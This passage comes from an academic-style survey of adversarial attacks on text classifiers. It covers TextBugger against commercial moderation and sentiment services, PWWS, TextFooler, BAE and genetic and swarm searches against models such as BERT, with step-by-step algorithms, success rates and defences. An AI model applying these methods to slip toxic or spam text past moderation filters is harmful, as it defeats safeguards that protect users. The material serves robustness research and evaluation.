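| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |

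TextBugger fooled Perspective in 60.1% of cases by changing about three words in a comment of average length. Earlier, Hosseini and colleagues had to search for such misspellings by hand. The Aylien result is much weaker evidence of a subtle attack, because changing 32% of the words means changing about 18 words in a 55-word comment.

The most useful edit depended on the service. On IMDB, inserted spaces were the most common edit against Amazon and Microsoft, while look-alike characters were the most common against IBM Watson and fastText.

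### Transfer from offline models

An attacker could avoid most queries by preparing texts on an offline model and sending only the finished versions. Li and colleagues tested the services on texts they had altered to fool their own three models. Success rates ranged from 14.5% to 31.4% for IMDB reviews, from 16.5% to 39.5% for Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and from 23.1% to 54.3% for toxic comments.

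These rates are well below those of the direct attack. On IMDB, the best transfer rate against Amazon was 25.1%, compared with 100%. But this test was harder than DeepWordBug's, which transferred texts between four similar LSTMs, because the attacker knew nothing about how the companies had built or trained their models. At one query per text, even a 20% rate could be worthwhile for a spammer with thousands of messages to send.

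### What human readers noticed

For the reader study, Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They drew 500 original and 500 altered texts from the IMDB and toxicity collections. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier, half in white-box attacks and half in black-box attacks. Workers labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and no worker could label more than 20. The researchers collected 3,177 valid answers, about three per text.

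The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Nearly all the mistakes in both groups involved a few ambiguously worded texts.

This is good evidence that the altered texts kept their labels, but weaker evidence that they kept their meaning. Workers chose between only two labels, and in an IMDB review with ten altered words they could still judge from the other 200. They could have answered correctly even if an edit had made a word unreadable or changed the reviewer's stated opinion of the script. They were not asked to compare an altered text with its original.

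Workers also marked any words that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of the attack's edits, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the edits are inconspicuous. However, the workers found only 38.0% of the errors already in the texts, so many of them were probably not reading closely. A moderator looking for tampering would probably catch more. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot, followed by look-alike characters. Workers often noticed a zero in place of "o" but seldom a 1 in place of "l". Replaced words were the hardest.

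### Spelling correction and retraining

Replaced words were also the hardest for software to correct. Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker, which undid fewer than 10% of the word replacements. It corrected the other edits much more often. On IMDB, it cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon and from 97.1% to 27.1% against IBM Watson. Against Perspective, the rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6%.

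These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the spelling checker ran on finished texts and the attack could not adapt to it. An attacker who expected the checker could replace more words and misspell fewer.

Adding 2,000 adversarial examples to the training data lowered the white-box attack's success rate to between 11.0% and 28.0%. Most of the retrained models lost some accuracy on normal text. The largest loss was on IMDB, where the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.3%. Li and colleagues point out that this defence requires examples of the attack, which a real attacker would not publish.

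### The services since 2018

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in the next version. The success rates therefore apply to the services as they were in 2018.

Several of the larger services are still running. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend features* lists three functions that closed to new customers on April 30, 2026, but sentiment analysis is not one of them. Google Cloud still offers sentiment analysis, according to *Natural Language AI*, and its *Natural Language release notes* record a second version of the programming interface in August 2023. Microsoft plans to retire its sentiment analysis on March 31, 2029. IBM ended its Natural Language Classifier on August 8, 2022, and referred customers to Watson Natural Language Understanding, which it still sells. Perspective is due to close at the end of December 2026.

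A service may have changed its model while keeping its name. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five moderation services in 2024 and found that the providers of four did not disclose what type of model they used. They swapped the names of social groups but did not misspell words, so the audit provides no new success rate for attacks like TextBugger.

Other researchers retested some of the services with altered spellings. In *Fall of Giants* (2021), Pajola and Conti inserted invisible characters into hateful tweets and affected 11 of 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) used misspellings people had written online. Its attacks fooled Google Cloud's sentiment service at least 80% of the time. This was no improvement on TextBugger, which had achieved 70.1% and 86.9% against Google on its two film collections.

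Perspective handled the same human misspellings better when they fell on random words. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, dropped from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of each sentence altered and to 0.82 with half. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of human misspellings, reported that accuracy fell by nearly 10% when a quarter of the text was altered. An attack that targets the important words should do more damage than either test. None of these results show how much the companies fixed, because the texts and edits differ from those of 2018.

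Perspective's developers treated the problem as unsolved. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with readable stand-ins, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model they tested, including the one then in service, performed worse as they replaced more letters. A new model that reads raw bytes, and so has no fixed vocabulary, did better than the others at every level of alteration. But when Jigsaw launched it in December 2021, it served only ten newly added languages, and English stayed on the older system.

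Researchers also used Perspective to measure toxicity, so the toxic text it missed could affect their results. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used the service, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter toxic text out of training data. A misspelled insult that Perspective missed could go uncounted in an evaluation or remain in the training data.

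## 2019: Word saliency and synonym replacement in PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) left DeepWordBug out of its comparisons because a spelling checker can remove many misspellings before a text reaches the classifier. Its example was a favourable review altered to read "This film has a special plcae in my herat". Pruthi and colleagues had just built a stronger defence, a word-recognition model that corrects the text before classification. It raised BERT's accuracy under the worst single-character edit from 45.8% to 75%. Tests of TextBugger had shown that real words are harder to correct.

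Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) is a new attack that uses only real words. It replaces ordinary words with synonyms and names with other names of the same type. Samanta and Mehta had already used synonyms in 2017, but their attack needed gradients, while PWWS is score-based. The main novelty of PWWS is the order in which it replaces words. It is still a common reference point for newer attacks such as *OASIS* (2026), and researchers later adapted it to diagnosis codes.

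Synonyms can also affect a word-level model in ways that misspellings can't. A misspelled word becomes the unknown token, but a synonym in the model's dictionary has its own vector, and the model may have learned to treat it quite differently from the original word. In the toy review "great film, funny script, dull ending", misspelling "funny" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.846 to 0.668. If the classifier gives "comical" a weight of −0.4, perhaps because reviewers used it to mock bad acting, replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the probability to 0.574 instead.

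Some synonyms lower the probability less than a misspelling does. If "grand" has a weight of +1.0, replacing "great" with it lowers the probability only to 0.769, compared with 0.550 for "graet". A word's saliency therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a synonym will change the probability, so PWWS also tests the synonyms themselves.

### Where the substitutes come from

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Many words have several senses, and PWWS puts the synonyms for all of them into one substitute set. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of the review "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for this sense of "recommend", but "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS may therefore write "I highly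 urge it".

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG's News articles to fool a BERT classifier. Only about 20% of the replacements matched the original word's sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense of the word, and 3.8% changed the word's form, for example from a verb to a noun. Software identified the senses and probably made some mistakes, but the mismatches are too common for those mistakes to explain most of them.

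Names, places, organizations and numbers rarely have synonyms, so PWWS treats them separately as named entities. It collects the entities that appear in a labelled set of texts and removes those that occur in texts of the true class. It then adds the most frequent remaining entity of the same type, such as another location for a location, to the set of possible substitutes.

The paper's examples suggest that the experiments used a looser rule. In negative film reviews, PWWS replaced numbers with 7, which Ren and colleagues describe as the most frequent number in positive reviews. One of those reviews already contained a 7, so 7 was not absent from the negative class. In the same review, the attack flipped the label by changing the number in "i gave this movie 1/10". This changed the reviewer's stated rating, so a reader might reasonably change their judgment too.

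To use the entity rule, the attacker needs a labelled collection of similar texts as well as access to the victim model's outputs. TextAttack's version of PWWS omits the rule for this reason.

### How PWWS chooses the order

For a text x with words x₁ to xₙ and true class y, the attack runs as follows:

1. Compute each word's saliency score sᵢ, exactly as in DeepWordBug's Replace-1.
2. Build each word's substitute set from its WordNet synonyms and, if it is a named entity, the chosen entity. Skip words with an empty set.
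3. Try every substitute w in the original text, with all other words unchanged. Keep the one that lowers the probability of y the most, and call the fall its gain:

   gᵢ = max over w of [P(y | x) − P(y | x with w in place of xᵢ)]

4. Turn the saliency scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

   φᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

5. Multiply each weight by the word's gain to get its final score, Hᵢ = φᵢ × gᵢ, and sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
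6. Insert the chosen substitutes in that order, keeping the earlier changes, until the label flips or no words remain.

The published algorithm does not check whether the altered text is grammatical or keeps its meaning. It relies on the substitute sets for both.

Suppose that "grand" and "comical" are the only substitutes available for the toy review. The scores are then:

| Word | Substitute | Saliency score | Softmax weight | Gain | Final score |
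|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | grand | 0.296 | 0.208 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| funny | comical | 0.177 | 0.185 | 0.271 | 0.050 |
| dull | none | −0.079 | 0.143 | – | – |
| film, script, ending | none | 0 | 0.155 each | – | – |

PWWS changes "funny" first, although "great" has the higher saliency score. The probability of a positive label falls to 0.574. Replacing "great" with "grand" then lowers it to 0.450, and the label becomes negative.

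An attack that ranked words by saliency alone would make the same two changes in the opposite order. PWWS makes fewer changes only when a stronger substitute is enough by itself to flip the label. For example, if "comical" had a weight of −0.8, replacing "funny" would lower the probability to 0.475 and flip the label, while the saliency-only attack would still replace "great" first.

The softmax gives saliency little influence. The ratio of two words' weights is e raised to the difference between their saliency scores, so "great" gets only about 13% more weight than "funny", whose gain is 3.5 times as large. A word whose removal takes the probability from 1 to 0 gets 2.7 times the weight of a word whose removal makes no difference. In a long review where no single word shifts the probability by more than 0.05, the highest weight is at most 11% above the lowest, and the order depends almost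 entirely on the gains. Ren and colleagues did not test an order based on the gains alone, so their experiments do not show whether the saliency weights help.

### Results on three collections

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with four other WordNet-based attacks on IMDB film reviews, AG's News articles in four categories and Yahoo! Answers questions in ten. One chose words and synonyms at random, and another estimated the effect of each synonym from the gradient. The other two picked the most damaging synonym for each word, as PWWS does, but one replaced words in reading order and the other in order of saliency. Each attack generated 2,000 altered texts.

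| Collection and victim model | Accuracy before attack | After random attack | After saliency-order attack | After PWWS | Words replaced, saliency order | Words replaced, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 86.6% | 45.4% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.9% | 37.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| AG's News, character-level CNN | 89.7% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 21.9% | 18.9% |
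| AG's News, word-level CNN | 90.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.0% | 74.5% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-level CNN | 96.0% | 82.1% | 66.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 25.4% |

PWWS lowered accuracy the most and replaced the fewest words in every test. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 9.5 percentage points more than replacing words in order of saliency. Saliency order was hardly better than reading order, which left accuracy at 10.0% on the IMDB convolutional network and did slightly better than saliency order on the IMDB LSTM. Choosing the most damaging synonym apparently mattered more than ranking words by saliency.

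On IMDB, PWWS flipped between 94% and 98% of the initially correct labels. On the other two datasets, it flipped 37% to 42%. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, but length probably also matters, since a 326-word review offers far more opportunities for replacement than a short news item. Their paper gives an average length of 278.6 words for AG's News, but *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives 38. The higher figure may be a count of characters.

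Some of the paper's examples need only one replacement. An article about South Korea was classified as World instead of Sci/Tech when "nuclear" became "atomic", and a favourable film review was classified as negative when "funny" became "laughable". The second replacement changes the review's meaning, because a laughable film is usually a bad one. These examples are not typical, since a replacement rate of 3.8% means about 12 words in an average IMDB review. On Yahoo! Answers, PWWS replaced between a quarter and slightly over a third of the words. That rate may include failed attacks, in which the algorithm replaces every word that has a substitute.

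The Yahoo! Answers results need more caution than the others. Yang and colleagues trained similar models on the same collection, but those models were only about 71% accurate before any attack, compared with 92% and 96% for Ren and colleagues' models. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the LSTM gave the correct class a probability of 10.04%, almost exactly the 10% that an even split among ten classes would give, so a tiny shift was enough to change the label.

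The IMDB figures also contain a smaller inconsistency. The paper reports an average fall in accuracy of 81.05 points and a largest fall of 84.03, but its detailed results give 81.96 and 82.86.

### What human readers noticed

Ren and colleagues asked six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify 300 original texts and their altered versions. The workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified each text.

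| Texts | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, altered | Model accuracy, altered | Suspicion, original | Suspicion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 98.0% | 93.0% | 22.0% | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 93.0% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| AG's News, character-level CNN | 63.9% | 58.0% | 69.0% | 2.62 | 2.89 |

Human accuracy fell by five or six points in each group, while TextBugger's edits had lowered it by less than one point in a separate study. The workers also found the altered texts more suspicious in all three groups. Ren and colleagues still concluded that the changes are hard to perceive, which is a generous reading of these results. The AG's News figures are weak evidence about successful attacks, because the model still classified 69% of the altered articles correctly.

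Replacing words can change the meaning of a short text more than that of a long one. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PWWS on film-review sentences averaging 17 words. Annotators agreed with the original label for 90.0% of the unaltered sentences, but for only 72.0% of the altered sentences that fooled an LSTM and 66.5% of those that fooled BERT. By this measure, a sizeable share of the apparent successes were not adversarial examples, because readers no longer saw the original sentiment.

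### Transfer and retraining

Ren and colleagues tested whether IMDB reviews altered to fool their convolutional network also fooled two close variants of it (one with an extra layer, the other with pretrained word vectors) and the bidirectional LSTM. PWWS transferred slightly less well than some other attacks to the variant with the extra layer and to the LSTM. But when every attack had to replace 10% of the words, PWWS transferred best. A plausible explanation is that PWWS normally stops as soon as it fools the first model, so its texts may lie just past that model's decision boundary. Further replacements would then push them past the boundaries of other models too.

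Adversarial examples transferred less well between models that differed more. In tests by Zang, Qi and colleagues, BERT still correctly classified 77.3% of the IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool an LSTM.

Ren and colleagues also generated up to 4,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews and added them to the convolutional network's training data. The network's accuracy on adversarial examples rose as they added more. It also became more accurate on normal reviews, unlike most of the models retrained on TextBugger's examples.

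A stricter test is to run the attack again on the retrained model. Zang, Qi and colleagues did this with an LSTM after adding 692 PWWS examples to its training data, an increase of 10%. The success rate of PWWS fell only from 73.3% to 69.8%.

### The cost of a fixed order

PWWS tries every substitute for every word before making its first change. For a text of 20 words with five substitutes each, this stage alone takes 121 queries. The ordinary greedy loop needs at most that many for a whole attack, and often far fewer, because it tests substitutes only for the words it reaches. After the first change, PWWS needs another query for each new combination of substitutes.

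*Searching for a Search Method* measured what this extra work achieves by comparing TextAttack's versions of several searches, using the same substitutes and constraints. The table shows the results against BERT, with queries averaged over successful attacks. HowNet is a database that supplies more substitutes per word than WordNet. The last column shows a greedy search that retests all remaining words after every change.

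| Texts and substitutes | Saliency order | PWWS | Greedy with retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, WordNet | 55.3%, 232 queries | 58.2%, 395 queries | 63.2%, 1,480 queries |
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 92.3%, 344 queries | 95.1%, 1,300 queries | 93.2%, 3,668 queries |
| Short film reviews, WordNet | 55.6%, 40 queries | 58.2%, 71 queries | 59.4%, 69 queries |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 53.6%, 58 queries | 73.6%, 205 queries | 78.6%, 214 queries |

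PWWS was a reasonable compromise on the longer Yelp reviews, but on the short film reviews, greedy search with retesting had a higher success rate for about the same number of queries. According to the study, PWWS may not be worth using, because it needs more queries than the saliency order and is usually less successful than retesting.

These figures apply to a slightly different attack from the original. Besides omitting named entities, TextAttack skips common function words and chooses each substitute again when it reaches the word. It also multiplies the softmax weight by one minus the true class's probability after the swap, instead of by the fall in that probability. This adds the same constant to every gain, so the gains differ less in relative terms and saliency has more influence on the order of replacement.

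The original attack fixes the order of replacements and the substitutes at the start, which causes problems when words interact. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either "great" or "funny". Replacing only one of them has no effect, so each has a gain of 0 and PWWS does not prioritize them, even though replacing both would flip the label. Yang and colleagues describe a related case, in which changing the three highest-ranked words fails but changing only the first and third succeeds. PWWS never tries that pair because it keeps every change it makes.

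PWWS often misses such combinations. Zang, Qi and colleagues kept the WordNet synonyms but replaced the greedy search with a swarm search, which develops many altered texts in parallel. With at most 25% of the words changed, the success rate against BERT on IMDB rose from 73.0% to 96.2%. So for at least 23% of the reviews, PWWS missed a combination of synonyms that fooled BERT.

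## 2018 to 2020: Other sources of substitutes and other ways to search

An attack that replaces words combines three choices: a source of substitutes, checks on them and a search method. PWWS takes its substitutes mainly from WordNet, doesn't check them further and replaces words in a fixed order. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried alternatives for all three, often several in the same paper, which made it hard to tell which change had made an attack stronger.

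### Where the substitutes come from

Ordinary word vectors can place opposites close together. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) therefore used counter-fitted vectors, which are trained further to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), used the same vectors.

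Counter-fitted vectors still don't distinguish between the senses of a word. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The neighbours of "pie" include "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" can mean either a shoemaker or a fruit dessert.

Zang, Qi and colleagues took substitutes from HowNet, which labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. On IMDB reviews, this rule gave an average of 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from counter-fitted vectors filtered by a language model. For "pie" in the phrase "the pie dish", WordNet had no substitutes and HowNet had 63, including other foods such as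 "ham" and "popcorn".

Three attacks from 2020 found substitutes with masked language models, which learn to fill gaps in a text from the surrounding words. The substitutes usually fit the sentence but can have the wrong meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may replace "good" with "bad". BAE rejects substitutes that make the text too different from the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, but it still allows smaller changes in meaning. In one restaurant review, it changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent".

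*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to find substitutes while leaving the original word in place. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving the word visible can produce a closer match. One pass through BERT also gives candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes known antonyms with a dictionary, though Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words remain. In one of their examples, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", which is a stronger claim.

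*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CLARE, an attack that can replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbouring words into one. It chooses the new word using a smaller version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. A merge can turn "New York" into "York", which is a different city, so CLARE also uses a similarity check to preserve meaning.

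Insertion helped BAE considerably. Against BERT, BAE with replacements alone was weaker than TextFooler on six of seven datasets, but it was stronger on all seven when it could both replace a word and insert another beside it. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%, BAE with replacements alone reduced it to 44.1%, and BAE with both reduced it to 19.2%.

### TextFooler and its checks

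TextFooler is a greedy attack with stricter checks than PWWS. It runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the victim model to get the word's importance score.
2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest, leaving out common function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the next word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. The paper requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
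4. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech.
5. Try each remaining neighbour in the text and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder rates the new text as too different. Query the victim model with the rest.
6. If any substitute flips the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the true class's probability most, if any does, and go to the next word.

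The importance score is the usual saliency score sᵢ, with a bonus when deleting the word changes the label from y to another class y′:

I(i) = sᵢ + [P(y′ | x without xᵢ) − P(y′ | x)]

With two classes, the bonus equals the saliency score, so the total doubles. The toy classifier gives "great film, dull ending" a 0.668 probability of being positive. Deleting "great" lowers that to 0.310 and flips the label, so the word scores 0.716 instead of 0.358.

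Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The last row is for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. TextFooler changes only the second sentence.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
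| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Pretraining gave BERT only limited protection. A word-level convolutional network did worse on IMDB, where its accuracy fell to 0% after the attack changed 3.5% of the words. On fake news, the attack could easily make the models classify real articles as fake, but getting them to classify fake articles as real was much harder.

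The ranking step mattered when the number of changes was fixed. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%.

TextFooler's sentence-similarity check weakened the attack but kept substitutes closer to the original words. In a review that mentions "melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot", but without the check it chose "mise". Removing the check lowered BERT's accuracy after the attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on short film reviews. On SNLI the difference was only 0.4 points.

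Even with the check, a text can drift from its original meaning, because the published algorithm compares each new version with the previous one. Ten small changes could therefore each pass, although the finished text might fail a comparison with the original. Some errors also depend on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a sentence about a kid running in a red hat. If "kid" becomes "girl", it no longer follows, so the model should change its answer.

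Li, Zhang and colleagues added a language model to TextFooler to remove substitutes that didn't fit the context. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp and from 56.1% to 23.1% on AG's News.

### The genetic algorithm

Instead of developing one altered text, Alzantot and colleagues developed 60 in parallel with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

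1. Make 60 copies of the original. In each, choose a random word, favouring words with many close neighbours, and find up to eight substitutes in the counter-fitted vectors. Keep the four that a language model rates as fitting best. Query the victim model with each and insert the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.
2. Stop if the best of the 60 texts flips the label. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation.
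3. Create 59 new texts. For each, choose two parents at random, favouring those that give the wrong class a higher probability, and take each word from one parent or the other with equal chance.
4. Replace one more word in each new text, as in step 1. Return to step 2, and give up after 20 generations.

This can find combinations that a greedy search misses. Suppose again that a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either "great" or "funny". One text may have lost "great" and another "funny", but both are still labeled positive. A child of those two texts has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both changes, which together flip the label.

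A full run with 60 texts and 20 generations can take nearly 5,000 queries because each new text takes up to four.

On IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, the attack flipped 97% of an LSTM's correct labels, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A baseline that repeatedly changed a single text succeeded on 52%. The baseline also chose its words at random, so the comparison does not show that the genetic algorithm beats a greedy search with a good ranking. On SNLI, where the second sentence averages nine words, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of pairs.

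### Particle swarm optimization

Zang, Qi and colleagues combined HowNet's substitutes with particle swarm optimization, a method modelled on flocks of birds. Each of 60 texts in the swarm is a particle. Each word in it has a velocity v, a number that controls how likely the word is to change. The search runs as follows:

1. Replace one random word in each copy of the original, and give every word a random velocity between −1 and 1.
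2. Query the victim model with every text. Record the best version of each text so far and the best text in the whole swarm, judged by the probability of the wrong class.
3. Stop if any text flips the label. Otherwise update each velocity:

   v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

4. Decide at random whether each text moves towards its own best version. If it does, copy each word from that version with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Then do the same with the swarm's best text.
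5. Replace another word in some of the texts, less often in those that already have many changes, and return to step 2. Give up after 20 rounds.

In the formula, x is the current word, p is the word at the same position in the text's own best version, and g is the word there in the swarm's best text. I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. Texts move less often towards their own best versions and more often towards the swarm's best as the search proceeds, so it explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising text.

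The printed formula seems to work against this aim. When ω is 0.8, a word with a velocity of 0 that differs from both best texts gets a new velocity of −0.4, which lowers its chance of being overwritten from 50% to 40%. If the word matches both, the chance rises to 60%, but overwriting it changes nothing. The swarm can still move towards its best texts, but more slowly than it would with the signs reversed.

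Zang, Qi and colleagues tested the substitutes and the search separately. On short film reviews, a greedy search with WordNet synonyms flipped 64.6% of BERT's correct labels. Replacing WordNet with HowNet raised this to 74.8%, replacing the greedy search with the swarm raised it to 80.9%, and doing both raised it to 91.2%. However, they did not give the searches equal numbers of queries. Their table also has identical figures in all six tests for HowNet with the genetic algorithm and counter-fitted vectors with the swarm, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

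### Comparing searches on equal terms

Published comparisons of whole attacks can contradict each other. Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 5.1% using 273 queries per review, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% using 743. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that TextFooler had the higher success rate on Yelp, at 77.0% compared with 71.8% for BERT-Attack.

*Searching for a Search Method*, which compared PWWS with other greedy searches, also tested the genetic algorithm, the particle swarm and HotFlip's beam search. It used three sets of substitutes, each with a part-of-speech check and a minimum similarity of 0.9 on the measures chosen for that set.

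The table shows success rates against BERT and the average number of queries per successful attack. The beam search kept eight texts.

| Texts and substitutes | Saliency order | Beam search | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, counter-fitted | 33.2%, 187 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 37.6%, 5,098 | 47.2%, 20,279 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 55.3%, 232 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 74.9%, 28,971 |
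| Yelp, HowNet | 92.3%, 344 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 96.6%, 62,346 |
| Short film reviews, counter-fitted | 17.8%, 28 | 21.8%, 175 | 21.8%, 516 | 21.8%, 2,413 |
| Short film reviews, WordNet | 55.6%, 40 | 65.8%, 303 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 65.4%, 2,078 |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 53.6%, 58 | 81.2%, 632 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 82.4%, 2,039 |

The choice of substitutes and checks often mattered more than the search. On Yelp, the success rate of attacks using the saliency order rose from 33.2% with counter-fitted vectors to 92.3% with HowNet. Replacing the saliency order with the swarm search added between 4 and 20 percentage points. The similarity checks also differed between the three sets of substitutes, so HowNet's larger number of words may not fully explain the difference.

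The swarm and the beam search were the most successful overall. Excluding one extreme case, the swarm needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as the beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher. Including that case raises the ratio to 10.8. The commercial sentiment service mentioned earlier charges 20 cents per 100 queries. At that price, the swarm's 62,346 queries would cost about $125 per review, and the saliency order's 344 would cost 69 cents.

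Text length explains much of the difference in how many queries these searches need. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, searching in saliency order takes a number of queries roughly proportional to W × T. Beam search grows with W² × T because it reconsiders every position after each change. For the genetic algorithm, the number of texts and generations matters more than length. The swarm search tries replacements across the whole text for each particle, so its query count depends on text length as well as the number of particles and iterations.

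When the study limited the number of queries, the saliency order did well early on both sets of reviews, but the greedy search with retesting and the beam search overtook it later. The genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged. Ranking was less useful on SNLI because its sentences are so short that an attacker can test substitutes right away.

The order of replacement also mattered less than TextFooler's test suggests. With WordNet substitutes on short film reviews, attacks that replaced words in random order succeeded 53.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for saliency order. Jin and colleagues had fixed the share of changed words in that test, whereas this attack could continue through the whole text, so a random order can make up for a poor start by changing more words. Beam search changed the fewest words. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, it changed 4.5%, compared with 9.0% for saliency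 order and 9.7% for swarm search.

These results weaken many claims that a new search is better. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on IMDB of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks used different checks. The original genetic and swarm programs also had an advantage over greedy searches, because they could combine two texts without checking that the result still met their own constraints. To show that a search is better, researchers need to compare it with others using the same substitutes, checks and query limit.

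### Attacks rebuilt in TextAttack

TextAttack makes such tests easier because it builds attacks from interchangeable parts. A researcher can keep TextFooler's substitutes and checks but replace its greedy search with a swarm search, or keep the whole attack and change its goal from misclassification to a bad translation. The library also stores the victim model's outputs, so a search that returns to the same text does not have to query the model again. This caching alone made the genetic attack five times as fast.

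The rebuilt attacks do not always match the originals. Morris and colleagues compared their success rates with the published ones:

| Attack and test | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, LSTM on IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE, BERT on short film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| Particle swarm, BERT on SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler, BERT on IMDB | 85.0% | 100% |
| TextFooler, BERT on AG's News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

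Some of these differences come from the victim models, which Morris and colleagues trained separately, and some come from the attacks. The genetic attack in this comparison is a later, faster version with a stricter language-model check. The rebuilt swarm attack pools HowNet substitutes from three datasets, which gives it more options. It also has no limit on the share of words changed, whereas Zang, Qi and colleagues rejected any text with more than 25% of its words changed. The rebuilt IMDB figures come from only 100 reviews.

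TextFooler's released code differs from its published description. According to TextAttack's notes, the code accepted neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in the paper. It also calculated sentence similarity as 1 minus the angle between two vectors but did not divide the angle by π. This mistake made the check much stricter, because a threshold of 0.5 then allowed a maximum angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of 90. TextAttack reproduces the stricter limit but skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words, so most SNLI sentences are not checked.

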